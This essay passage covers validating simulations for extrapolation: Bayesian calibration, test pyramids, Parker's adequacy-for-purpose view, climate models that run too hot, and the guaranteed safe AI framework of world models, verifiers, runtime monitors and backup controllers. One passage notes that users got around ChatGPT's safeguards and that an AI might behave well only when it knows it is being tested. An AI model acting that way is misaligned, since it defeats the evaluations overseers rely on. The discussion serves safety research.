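Extrapolating to a mass of 5 is reasonable because, although that mass is well outside the tested range for the whole system, it moves the damper at speeds already reached in both tests. The argument would fail for a mass of 0.5, because the damper would move faster and heat up more than in either test.

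However, the successful prediction is weak evidence for the method. In the linear model, raising *c* by 0.04 changes the maximum speed at a mass of 5 by less than 1 per cent, and removing the damper raises it by only 17 per cent, so even a crude treatment of the damper could hardly have caused a large error in the prediction. Oliver and colleagues also wrote the true equations themselves, so they could make sure that the hint about the warm damper was correct and that nothing else in the model was wrong.

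The example is better evidence about what justifies an extrapolation. In the second and third cases, the engineers have the same equations and readings and could use the same error term. Only knowing why the model fails justifies using that term at a mass of 5.

### Extrapolating the wear of mirror coatings

In a more realistic trial from chip manufacturing, Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, study the layered mirrors in extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. When the mirrors get hot, their layers diffuse into each other and reflect less light. A Chinese lithography company supplied 100 measurements taken after heating at 250 to 500 degrees. Li and Xiong altered the measurements before publication to protect the company's secrets.

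Their simulation is a simple formula for diffusion with two unknown constants, one for how well a barrier layer blocks diffusion and one for how strongly diffusion depends on temperature. They calibrated it on the measurements at 400 degrees or below and predicted the rest, using five statistical methods that all place the error term on the output.

| Method | Typical error in reflectance above 400 degrees | Measurements inside the 90 per cent range |
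|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan's method | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Orthogonal Gaussian process | 0.023 | 60% |
| Bayesian projected calibration | 0.113 | 0% |
| Bayesian discrepancy decomposition | 0.028 | 100% |
| Li and Xiong's extension of it | 0.011 | 100% |

The formula allows a maximum reflectance of 0.68. The best method's typical error was less than 2 per cent of that maximum, and the worst method's was about 17 per cent. All five methods used the same formula and measurements. A plausible physical model was therefore not enough for the extrapolation to succeed, and the result depended heavily on how the statisticians separated the model's constants from its error. Li and Xiong explain that a flexible error term can compensate for a wrong constant within the tested range. Outside that range, no data guide the error term, and the wrong constant makes the predictions inaccurate.

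Bayesian projected calibration was the worst method, but the engineer could not have known this from how certain its fit appeared. It gave narrow, stable estimates of both constants, yet none of the high-temperature measurements fell inside its ranges. Li and Xiong's method did best in a test that they designed, so others will need to try it on different systems. The problem was also easier than the one Oliver and colleagues address, because the engineer had measured the quantity of interest itself, though only at lower temperatures.

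### Linking tests of parts to a prediction for the whole

A simulation of a complete weapon or engine contains many embedded models. Oliver and colleagues describe the tests as a pyramid, with single effects at the base and the whole system at the top. The simple experiments at the base each involve one or two embedded models, which makes them ideal for calibration. Experiments higher up are less useful for calibration but essential for validation, because they can show whether the embedded models still work in combination. Experiments on the complete system may also reveal something that nobody had thought to model.

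Hierarchical Bayesian assessment joins these levels in a single probability model. Suppose that engineers estimate a joint's damping as 0.10 from tests on materials and 0.16 from tests on components, each with a standard error of 0.02. If they assume that both tests measure the same number, Bayes' theorem gives a combined estimate of 0.13 with a standard error of 0.014, which is more precise than either test alone even though the tests disagree. In a hierarchical model, each level can have its own value, drawn from a common distribution whose spread the engineers also estimate. The complete system's value is another draw from that distribution, so disagreement between the levels widens the uncertainty in the prediction.

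*Bayesian Calibration for Prediction in a Multi-Output Transposition Context* (2024) compares two closely related approaches, a hierarchical model and an embedded error term. In both, the model's constants follow a distribution that the engineers must estimate. In the hierarchical version, the data update both the constants and the distribution, whereas with the embedded term they update only the distribution.

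Some tests also matter more to the final prediction than others. *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest* (Paquette-Rufiange, Prudhomme and Laforest, 2023) describes two ways to account for this. Li and Mahadevan score how reliable each lower-level model is and use sensitivity analysis to measure how closely that model relates to the model of the full system. Hamilton and Hills look for a combination of tests whose sensitivities match those of the quantity of interest.

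A small example shows how the second idea works. Suppose the final prediction changes by 3 units for each 1 per cent change in a material's stiffness and by 4 units for each 1 per cent change in friction. Test A responds by 1 unit to stiffness and not at all to friction. Test B responds by 1 unit to stiffness and 2 to friction. Test A plus twice test B therefore responds by 3 units to stiffness and 4 to friction, the same as the prediction. If the simulation was wrong by 0.3 units in test A and 0.2 in test B, the engineer would expect an error of 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7 units in the prediction. If neither test had responded to friction, no combination would have matched, and the engineer would have known a test was missing.

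The calculation assumes that the simulation's errors behave as if they came from wrong values of stiffness and friction. An error with another cause, such as a missing process, might not follow the same weights.

In *A Paradigm of Model Validation and Validated Models for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions* (2007), Romero questions whether engineers can build up confidence from the parts, using the example of a weapon engulfed in a fuel fire. Engineers can't construct a fire in stages, with combustion first, then turbulence and then soot, so the lower levels of the pyramid don't exist for it.

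Engineers can also divide an allowed error among the parts in more than one way. Suppose the predicted temperature inside the weapon may be wrong by 10 per cent, and the engineers allot 2 per cent to heat flow within the weapon and 8 per cent to the fire. In Romero's illustration, they could meet the 2 per cent limit with errors of 18 per cent in the model of the insulating foam and 30 per cent in the model of heat transfer between touching surfaces, or with errors of 20 and 10 per cent. A heat-transfer model with an error of 25 per cent would pass under the first division and fail under the second. Romero concludes that engineers should judge accuracy for the whole system, but they often can't experiment at that level.

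### Choosing experiments for a quantity nobody can measure

Weighting the tests afterwards can't help much if the engineers ran the wrong ones. Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues therefore look for the most relevant experiment in advance. They calculate how strongly the quantity of interest depends on each input in the situation that matters. Then they search the available laboratory conditions for those where the quantity depends on the inputs in the most similar way.

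Their example is a 50-gram ball, 1 centimetre across, shot straight up at 100 metres per second. The engineers want to know how high it will go. Their model assumes that air resistance is proportional to speed, which badly underestimates the resistance on a fast ball. The model gives a height of about 510 metres, and the true height is 80 to 110 metres lower. In the example, the engineers don't know this, and their laboratory can launch only balls that weigh at least 1 kilogram and are at least 5 centimetres across.

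One sensible-looking test launches a 2.5-kilogram ball at 20 metres per second. Its diameter and speed give it the same Reynolds number, a standard measure of how a fluid flows around an object, as the ball the engineers care about. The model is almost certainly wrong by less than half a metre, so it would probably pass. But the ball is so heavy and slow that air resistance hardly affects it, so the test reveals almost nothing about the faulty part of the model. The method of Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues selects a test with a 1-kilogram ball, 10 centimetres across, launched at about 100 metres per second. The model is then wrong by 280 to 310 metres, so the engineers discover the fault in time.

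They can choose what to measure in the same way. In this experiment, the ball's maximum height depends on the inputs exactly as the quantity of interest does, but its acceleration never does. In a second example, about river pollution, the best place to release a test pollutant depends on which stretch of river the engineers care about. A good test of a model for one quantity may therefore be a poor test of the same model for another.

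The method doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, as its authors acknowledge. The engineers calculate the sensitivities from the model they want to test, so if the model is faulty, they may miss an input that matters. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models* (2026), whose title describes experiments planned in sequence with the prediction in mind.

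### Rejecting a model whose calibrations disagree

Engineers can also compare what different experiments imply for the prediction. Babuška, Nobile and Tempone (2008), in *A systematic approach to model validation based on Bayesian updates*, developed a test of this kind for a challenge problem posed by Sandia. As Oliver and colleagues explain, the main difficulty was an elastic modulus, or stiffness, that varied unpredictably from place to place. Engineers could always adjust the stiffness to match one experiment, but different experiments might call for different adjustments. In the test, engineers compare the resulting predictions of the quantity of interest and reject the model if they differ by more than a set tolerance.

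Suppose two experiments give values of 200 and 180 gigapascals for a beam's stiffness. Sag is inversely proportional to stiffness, so if the first value gives a predicted sag of 9.0 millimetres in the finished structure, the second gives 10.0. These predictions differ by 11 per cent, so engineers with a tolerance of 10 per cent would reject the model. If they instead wanted to predict the frequency at which the structure vibrates, which varies with the square root of stiffness, the two values would give 50.0 and 47.4 cycles per second. These differ by only about 5 per cent, so the engineers would accept the same model.

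In practice each calibration gives a distribution of predictions and not a single number. Oden and Prudhomme (2011), in *Control of modeling error in calibration and validation processes*, plot the cumulative curves of the two distributions and measure the largest gap between them along the axis of the predicted quantity:

*D* = max over *y* of |*F_C*⁻¹(*y*) − *F_V*⁻¹(*y*)|

*F_C* is the curve after calibration, *F_V* is the curve after the validation experiment, and *y* runs from 0 to 1. The model passes if *D* is below the tolerance. They stress that the tolerance is subjective, and that passing means only that these particular tests did not invalidate the model.

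Their version can be too lenient, because the second calibration starts from the result of the first. If the 200 gigapascals came from ten measurements and the 180 from a single one of the same quality, the updated stiffness is 198, which predicts a sag of 9.1 millimetres. The prediction then barely reflects the disagreement, although the new experiment contradicts the old ones as much as before. Calibrating the model separately on each experiment avoids this.

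Oliver and colleagues point out that the test also requires a model flexible enough to fit each experiment separately. Many engineering models aren't that flexible, and in the first spring-and-damper case the model couldn't match the readings even for a single mass. The engineers need an explicit error term there, because comparing two calibrations ignores the misfit remaining in each.

Agreement between calibrations also doesn't show that the model is right. If the metal part didn't creep in tests at 400 and 800 degrees, calibrations to those tests may agree perfectly about its behaviour at 1,200, even if it would creep at that temperature.

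### What can pass every step

Oliver and colleagues admit that their whole procedure has the same weakness. If a system contains a phenomenon that nobody has recognised, no embedded model will represent it. If the quantity of interest depends heavily on that phenomenon but the measured quantities don't, the data will still look plausible. A sensitivity analysis can't vary something that isn't in the equations, and even the predictive assessment, which is meant to find gaps in the tests, would not reveal the omission.

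Even familiar components can produce new effects when combined. Romero gives the example of putting an object into a fire. In an open fire in still air, differences in buoyancy mix the fuel and air. An object adds swirling flow along its surface, which changes the mixing, the burning and the heat that reaches the object. A turbulence model that worked well for the fire alone may fail once the object is added. By the standards of predictive validation, engineers who foresaw the extra flow would recognize that the model was outside its range, but those who described its range only by temperature and fuel would not.

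A wrong theory can also go unnoticed if engineers class it as reliable at the start, because they then look for errors only in the embedded models and take the other equations as given. For example, they might class the perfect-gas law as reliable after low-speed wind tunnel tests, then simulate a spacecraft entering an atmosphere without giving the law an error term or checking its range of validity. Oliver and colleagues concede that their process may not detect such a mistake, because it does not require engineers to test this outside knowledge.

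## The view that trust belongs to a use and not to a model

On the adequacy-for-purpose view, engineers should ask whether a model will do a particular job, not whether it is good in general. For example, success in low-speed tests supports using the perfect-gas law at low speeds, but doesn't justify trusting it for a spacecraft. Scientists had recommended judging models this way for decades without explaining exactly what it meant. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, provides definitions under which an extrapolation is a new use of the model and needs its own evidence.

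### What a successful test confirms

Oreskes and colleagues warned that data can confirm a model only by degrees. Parker thinks even this claim is too strong. Confirming a hypothesis means giving some support to the claim that it is true, but modellers usually know from the start that parts of their model are false. For example, a model that treats air as a perfect gas still rests on a false assumption even if its results match wind tunnel data. Modellers sometimes misrepresent a system on purpose, such as by leaving out a process to see how much it contributes.

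Parker's practical concern is that people who believe a test has confirmed "the model" tend to trust its other results too, including those that depend on its false parts. They would do better to test a narrower claim, such as "this program predicts the lift on wings of this type to within 5 per cent at low speed". That claim can be true even though the program's equations are false, and its wording makes clear that it does not cover spacecraft.

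### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

Parker defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate for a purpose *in an instance* if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate *in a type of use* if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose.

Suppose the simulation of the metal part gives the right stress at 1,200 degrees only because two errors cancel. It is adequate in that instance, but a manufacturer who plans to sell thousands of parts for different hot machines needs the second kind of adequacy. Parker thinks a model is unlikely to have that kind by luck, unless someone defines the type of use so narrowly that it covers only a few occasions.

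Parker sets no percentage for how likely success must be, because that depends on how much is at stake. The definition also concerns what would happen if people used the model in that way, whether or not they ever do. A simulation of a reactor accident can therefore be adequate even if the accident never occurs, though its adequacy would then be hard to confirm.

Adequacy is all or nothing, but people can achieve many purposes to different degrees, so Parker adds a graded measure, fitness. The evaluator ranks the possible achievements from the least acceptable to the most desirable, {*P*_min, …, *P*_max}. The higher the achievement a model is adequate for, the fitter it is. For example, if engineers using one model almost always predict a beam's sag to within 10 per cent, and those using another almost always predict it to within 5 per cent, the second model is fitter for predicting sag.

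### The problem space

Philosophers who write about models have mostly discussed how a model relates to the thing it represents. Parker argues that an adequate model must also suit the people using it, their method, the circumstances and the goal, and calls the whole combination a problem space.

Her main example is a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near the coast. The last column of the table gives examples of changes that might make such a model inadequate.

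| Part of the problem space | In the storm surge example | A change that might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The surge at particular places on the US coast | A coast with a differently shaped seabed |
| User | Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center | Staff who don't know the model's usual errors |
| Method | The forecasters' normal procedure | Fewer observations of the approaching storm |
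| Circumstances | Working computers and a climate like today's | Higher seas and different storms |
| Goal | Predicting whether the surge will pass set danger levels within 48 hours | Predicting its exact height |

Suppose that only the climate changes. The forecasters run the same program in the same way, and its equations still describe moving water just as well. But higher seas might flood land that the program treats as permanently dry, and the forecasters might then miss dangerous surges that they would have predicted before. The model would no longer be adequate for this use, though no one had changed it.

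Whether this happens depends on why the model worked. If it worked because it represents the physics of surges accurately, it may keep working, but if forecasters had learned from experience to correct its errors in today's storms, their corrections may no longer be right. A long record of successful forecasts in today's climate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

In Parker's terms, a new application domain is a new type of use. The engineer with the metal part has evidence about using the simulation between room temperature and 800 degrees. To use it at 1,200 degrees, the engineer needs either separate evidence or a reason to think the old evidence still applies. The type of use can also change within the validation domain, as when an engineer runs the simulation at 600 degrees with a much coarser grid, or hands it to a customer who doesn't know its limits.

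The goal also affects how much evidence is necessary. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, give the example of a rain gauge that reads 35 millimetres but loses some rain to the wind. A meteorologist who knows that it reads low can't give the exact rainfall, but can be sure that more than 10 millimetres fell. Similarly, suppose the engineer knows that leaving out creep can only make the predicted stretching too small. If the simulated part stretches past its limit at 1,200 degrees, the engineer has good reason to reject the design, but if it stays within the limit, the engineer has learned very little. The simulation is therefore adequate for rejecting designs at that temperature but not for approving them. In guaranteed safe AI, the safety specification would set the goal, and the world model would have to be adequate for it.

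### Gathering evidence of adequacy

The most direct way to assess a model is to try it on a sample of the uses in question. If it succeeds in all of 59 uses picked at random from a given type, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that it succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. A less reliable model would pass all 59 trials less than 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Parker stresses that the sample must be random, or at least not unusually easy. Such a sample normally doesn't exist for an extrapolation. For example, evaluators need to know whether a model can predict where radioactive material from a reactor would go before any leak has occurred to test it on.

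Evaluators can instead test the model in a related use, for example by checking whether it predicts how other materials spread in other places. Parker warns that this may provide only weak support. If the tests were on flat ground and the reactor is among hills, good results may not carry over, and Parker admits it can be quite hard to tell how much they do.

How a model is built can also be evidence. Some climate models have a "slab ocean", which warms and cools but has no currents, so an evaluator can be very confident, without running any tests, that these models can't show how currents will change as the planet warms. This evidence is especially useful for extrapolation because it doesn't require data from the new conditions. But it is better for ruling models out than for approving them, because evaluators can only look for processes they know about.

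Tests of a model's components are hard to interpret because an error in one component does no harm if another part of the model, or a later correction, reliably cancels it. Engineers might require a component's output to stay within 5 per cent of the measured value, but a model with a component that fails this test can still be adequate. Someone who only wants to know how accurately a model represents a system can check one feature at a time, whereas someone judging its adequacy often has to consider the features together. Parker allows evaluators to include succeeding for the right reasons in the model's purpose, as Oberkampf and colleagues want, but doesn't require it. Evaluators should require it for extrapolation, since the errors may stop cancelling under new conditions.

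Parker's main practical example is a model of the Rhine delta, which Haasnoot and colleagues built to compare Dutch water policies up to 2100. It had to be fast, because the planners had five years to explore many options. Evaluators checked whether it correctly put the levels of important lakes above or below the point where serious damage begins, in years with records. They couldn't test its predictions for future climates, so they asked experts whether it responded plausibly to changes such as altered dikes. Haasnoot and colleagues answered yes to a series of such questions and concluded that the model was adequate, but, as Parker notes, they didn't explain why those answers were enough. Experts can recognise an implausible response only if they already know roughly how the delta would behave, so their approval is the weakest evidence in the conditions that differ most from those they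 know.

### Climate models that run too hot

Climate projection is a difficult case for any account of model evaluation. Scientists run models under several scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions, at most one of which will happen. They also use the same models for many purposes, and in its latest assessment the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged some models differently depending on the purpose.

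The models came from CMIP6, the sixth round of an international project in which research centres run the same experiments on their own models. Scientists often compare such models by their equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. A review of historical records, ancient climates and physical processes had found that this sensitivity was very likely between 2.2 and 4.9 degrees Celsius. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18 per cent of the CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above 5 degrees. Many of these "hot" models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age also had trouble reproducing it.

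The IPCC had usually treated all models as equally credible and averaged them. This time it gave more weight to models that matched the historical record, and combined their projections with those of a simpler model tuned to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. This reduced the projected warming from 2015–2020 to 2100 by 15 to 29 per cent compared with the plain average, depending on the scenario.

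But as RealClimate (2021) explains, the IPCC still used the hot models in its maps of the world at 1.5, 2 or 4 degrees of warming. For the 2-degree map, scientists take each model's results from when it reaches 2 degrees, whatever the year. A hot model reaches 2 degrees too early, but its rainfall pattern at that point may be as good as any other model's. The maps leave out the date, so the timing error matters much less, although Carbon Brief cautions that the speed of warming can affect some results.

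The abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) presents these decisions as an example of the adequacy-for-purpose approach. If scientists had asked only whether the hot models were good, they would have faced an awkward choice, because many of these models had sophisticated physics and did well on other tests. Discarding them would also have had drawbacks, since keeping only models with a sensitivity between 2.5 and 4 degrees removes 60 per cent of CMIP6, and sensitivity is a poor guide to some local risks, such as drought in the south-western United States. *Regional Impacts Poorly Constrained by Climate Sensitivity* (Swaminathan, 2024) discusses the proposal to exclude hot models from studies of regional impacts. The US Geological Survey's *Approaches for Using CMIP Projections in Climate Model Ensembles* describes four ways of handling the models and bases the choice on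 the place, the goal and how much risk the user can accept.

The episode shows that scientists can have good reasons to judge the same model differently for different purposes, but it doesn't show that the models they kept are adequate for predicting the climate of 2100. Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Benchmarking of Climate Models*, warn that a model can match observations well and still not give reliable projections. The ice age is a valuable test because its climate was so different from today's, but it was colder, and the projections are for a warmer world. Earlier generations of models provide some direct evidence, because their projections have tracked later temperatures reasonably well, according to the book *Climate Science*. But those projections have so far been tested against only a few decades of warming. For the rest of the century, scientists have to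 rely on their understanding of the physics, as Oliver and colleagues would advise.

### Whether anyone can know beforehand

The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that scientists often can't establish whether a climate model is adequate for predicting long-term change within a stated margin. Katzav would rather they ask whether its results are "real possibilities", meaning roughly that nobody has good reason to rule them out.

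Parker answers that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. If evaluators can't tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, they can look for a less demanding purpose that is still useful. Climate scientists already do something like this. The IPCC considers it extremely likely that humans caused more than half of the warming since 1950, but doesn't commit to an exact share.

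This works well when the easier purpose is enough for the decision. Learning that a part might fail at 1,200 degrees gives an engineer a reason to test it, but to certify the part the engineer has to rule failure out, and a list of possibilities can't do that. Parker accepts that evaluators will sometimes remain unsure whether a model is adequate for anything they care about, and calls this an unfortunate fact about what people can know. This is a fair defence of her definitions, but it means that they only identify what the engineer would have to show and don't make extrapolation any safer.

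### Whether adequacy comes down to accuracy

A critic might say that the important thing about a model is how accurately it represents the world. As computers improve, practical limits such as running time should matter less, and the most accurate models should serve almost every purpose.

Parker agrees that very accurate models are desirable for many purposes, but a model can be too slow for a decision or too complicated for its users to understand. Morrison and Harvard point out that climate models have become more complex and more finely resolved, but argue that this doesn't guarantee they will be more adequate. A more detailed model may have more components that nobody can check separately.

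For extrapolation, however, the critic is closer to the truth than Parker's reply suggests. When engineers can't collect data from the new use, they have to rely mostly on evidence that the model correctly represents the processes that will matter there. A simulation of the metal part may be adequate even if it gets colour and magnetism completely wrong, but not if it leaves out creep. The purpose determines which inaccuracies are acceptable, and the engineer still has to find out which ones the model has.

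### When the makers of data do not know its uses

A more recent objection concerns data. Scientists rarely use measurements exactly as instruments record them. For example, they might correct the rain gauge's reading from 35 millimetres to 41 to account for wind. Philosophers call such a processed dataset a data model, and Bokulich and Parker argue that people should judge data models, too, by their adequacy for a purpose.

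Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, replies that this can be a poor way to evaluate data when different people produce and use it. Wallis's example is software for analysing microbiomes, the communities of microbes in places such as the human gut. The same difficulty can arise with the rain gauge. The person who corrects the readings may not know whether someone will later use them to estimate annual rainfall or to study a single storm, and so can't say whether they are adequate. The later user knows the purpose but may not know what corrections were made. Wallis also proposes separating three meanings of "data model".

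Bokulich and Parker had already recognised that scientists often reuse data for new purposes, and that the data's history then matters. Good records would help later users only if they can understand them. Wallis's objection is about data models, but simulations often pass between people in the same way. The engineers who wrote the program for the metal part may never hear that a customer wants to run it at 1,200 degrees, and the customer may not know that the engineers left out creep.

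## The view that guaranteed bounds can stand in for accurate predictions

An engineer can approve the metal part without knowing exactly how far it will stretch at 1,200 degrees. Suppose the part works until creep has stretched it by 1 per cent, and the engineer can show that it never creeps faster than 0.001 per cent an hour at that temperature. It will then last at least 1,000 hours, however far below that limit the true rate is. Guaranteed safe AI relies on bounds like this one because nobody can predict exactly how people, markets or ecosystems will respond to an AI system.

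### World model, safety specification and verifier

Companies mostly check AI systems by testing them and asking people to provoke bad behaviour. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that such tests can reveal dangers but can't rule them out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. An AI system might even recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

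They propose that developers prove safety instead, using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For example, a robot might carry goods along a warehouse aisle where people also walk. The world model describes how the robot and the people can move. The safety specification forbids the robot to touch anyone while it is moving. The verifier is a program that tries to prove that the robot will obey the specification in every situation the world model allows. If it can't prove this, it may still be able to prove an upper limit on the probability of a collision. The AI that steers the robot can remain a black box, because its commands take effect only if the verifier approves them.

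Without a world model, the verifier could only prove claims about the AI's outputs, such as that the AI never commands a speed above 2 metres per second. Whether a robot moving at that speed hurts anyone depends on where people are and how quickly it can brake, which are facts about the warehouse.

The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification. It can leave out everything else, so a model of the warehouse can ignore the price of the goods. But the verifier can't check whether the model meets this requirement, since it only compares the AI's behaviour with the model. If the designers forget that the floor is sometimes wet, the robot may take twice as far to stop as it does in the model, and the proof will still be mathematically correct.

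### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if built successfully. The last column of the table lists what a user would have to trust outside the tested conditions.

| Level | World model | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data and the program | Whatever the AI happened to learn |
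| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | The simulator's learned patterns |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it takes established human-made models seriously enough | The learned causes and their probabilities |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited | The experts' understanding of the causes |
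| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the world |

Moving from level 1 to level 4 resembles the argument of Oliver and colleagues that trusted theory can support predictions beyond the data. Users of a black-box simulator trained on an ordinary warehouse have no reason to believe its predictions for a crowded one, whereas the laws of motion are the same in both. Level 5 requires no extrapolation, but it works best for specifications that hardly mention the world, such as the requirement that a translated computer program give the same results as the original, which can be proved for all possible worlds. It is impossible to prove that the robot never injures anyone in any possible world, since in some of them its brakes don't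 work.

For level 4, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the limits of the theory into the specification. Physics is unfinished, but physicists have good reason to think that their best theories are accurate in some domains. The verifier would have to prove both that the system is safe according to those theories and that it never leaves those domains. The engineer with the metal part could do the same by adding a requirement that the metal never exceeds 800 degrees. This prevents extrapolation, but the engineer would have to refuse the customer who wants 1,200. The main obstacle at level 4 is the immense amount of computing needed to derive a machine's behaviour from fundamental physics. Researchers might reduce it by building models in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

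Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft and car controllers, which operate in known or controlled surroundings. They may need machine learning to model human users, economies and ecosystems. Language models could write the world model as a readable program for experts to audit, though the program might not be very accurate. Alternatively, a system could learn a distribution of possible models from data, which helps only if the distribution assigns enough probability to unknown possibilities. One system can also combine strict models of its machinery with weaker models of the people around it.

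### Why the model need not be exact

People are the hardest part of the warehouse to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose a nondeterministic model instead, which gives a set of possible actions for each person without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier has to prove the robot safe for all of these actions.

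Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It covers 1 metre while reacting and another metre while braking, so it stops after 2 metres and 1.5 seconds. The world model allows a worker to stand still, walk away, turn round or come straight towards the robot, at any speed up to 2 metres per second. The worker can cover at most 3 metres in that time. If the robot starts to stop whenever someone comes within 5 metres, it will be stationary before anyone can reach it.

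The proof holds for a worker who is distracted, confused or trying to get hit, and the designers don't need a theory of why people walk where they do. The model is a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. For example, it allows a worker to instantly reverse direction at full speed, which no one can do. This may make the robot stop unnecessarily, but it can't make the proof wrong.

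In a version without probabilities, the condition for soundness is

*α*(*f*(*x*)) ⊆ *g*(*α*(*x*))

Here *x* is the state of the real warehouse and *f*(*x*) is the set of states that could follow it. *α* translates real states into the simpler terms of the model, for instance by representing a worker only by their position on the floor. *g* gives the states the model allows next. The condition requires the model to allow everything that can really happen next. Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general version in which the dynamics can also be random.

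A sound overapproximation can only overstate the danger, so an engineer can use it to approve a design but shouldn't reject one just because the proof fails. The simulation without creep, by contrast, could be used only to reject designs.

Designers still have to extrapolate, but the claim they extrapolate is much weaker. They need to know only that nobody in a warehouse unlike any they have studied will move faster than 2 metres per second, not where each worker will go. If someone runs at 4 metres per second, that person can cover 6 metres while the robot is stopping, and the 5-metre rule fails. The designers could choose a limit that nobody will ever break, but a sound bound can still be too loose to use. No sprinter has reached 13 metres per second, so with that limit the proof would hold for everyone. The robot would then have to stop whenever anyone came within 21.5 metres, and in a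 busy warehouse it might never move.

### How often the model may be wrong

A designer who chooses the limit of 2 metres per second accepts that the model will sometimes be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include this in the guarantee. Suppose that the verifier has proved the system safe for *n* steps according to the world model, and that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most *ε*. The system will then be safe in the real world with probability at least

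(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

This is the probability that the model is right at every step, provided that *ε* also limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model was right at all earlier steps. The true probability of safety may be higher, because many errors do no harm. For example, a worker may run in the opposite direction.

| Steps | *ε* = 0.001 | *ε* = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |
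| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.37 |

A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time guarantees safety over 1,000 steps with a probability of only 0.37. To raise that probability to 0.999, the designers need a model that is wrong at most once in a million steps.

The formula takes *ε* as given, so designers need separate evidence for its value. For a nondeterministic model, an error is an event outside the permitted set, so they can count errors, such as workers moving faster than 2 metres per second. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But if the true rate were exactly one in a million, the car would still have a 37 per cent chance of a perfect record. To be 95 per cent confident that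 the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million miles without a failure.

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below *ε* takes about 3/*ε* steps without an error. If a deployment lasts *n* steps and should be safe with a probability of 0.999, *ε* has to be about 0.001/*n*, so the designers need about 3,000*n* error-free steps. The test must therefore last 3,000 times as long as the deployment, whatever the length of a step. An hour-long deployment requires about four months of error-free observation, and a year-long one requires 3,000 years, or one year with 3,000 robots.

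Designers might need less testing if they combine components. If two sensors each miss a person once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million times. Checking each sensor takes about 3,000 trials, while checking the pair directly takes about 3 million. But the failures may not be independent. Darkness could make two cameras fail at once, and two world models could omit the same thing because their developers read the same textbooks.

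Even with millions of observations, the designers know *ε* only for the conditions they observed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars, and the million miles would then no longer show how safe the cars are. The researchers also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and advise designers to assume that conditions will change. The error that Roy and Oberkampf extrapolated had the same weakness, and here the exponent in the formula magnifies any mistake.

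Physical reasoning can sometimes justify a bound when counting can't. The limit of 13 metres per second follows from what human bodies can do, so establishing it doesn't require a count of warehouse workers. Dalrymple and colleagues also hope that a rigorous theory of how neural networks generalise might one day justify extrapolating from a limited validation domain. But no comparable limit is available for most of the behaviour relevant to an advanced AI system, such as how people respond to its advice.

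### Short horizons, runtime monitors and backup controllers

Because the model may still be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues add safeguards to limit the damage. The simplest is to approve the AI's plans for only a short time. The system must then pass verification again, or shut down or enter a safe mode. Shorter periods are also easier to verify, because there are fewer possible futures to check.

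If *ε* stays the same, dividing a year into hours doesn't change the chance of at least one error during the year. The benefit comes from measuring the workers' positions again at the start of each hour, so that the model can't carry forward its mistakes from the hour before. People can also repair or replace a model that has started to fail.

A runtime monitor checks for such failures by continuously comparing observations with what the model allows, and triggers a fallback when they disagree. For the metal part, a strain gauge could reveal that the model is wrong by showing that the part is stretching faster than 0.001 per cent an hour. Because creep is slow, the operators may then have days to cool the machine. A monitor's value depends on how much time passes between the first visible disagreement and the harm, so it is less useful against a crack that runs through the metal in a millisecond.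 It is also less useful against an effect that no sensor measures.

The fallback has to be safe too. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they want a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. In their self-driving car example, the backup has a smaller specification than the main system and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings. It might only have to stop the car without hitting anything, rather than reach the destination. Because it has less to achieve, it can be safe in conditions where the main controller's model no longer holds.

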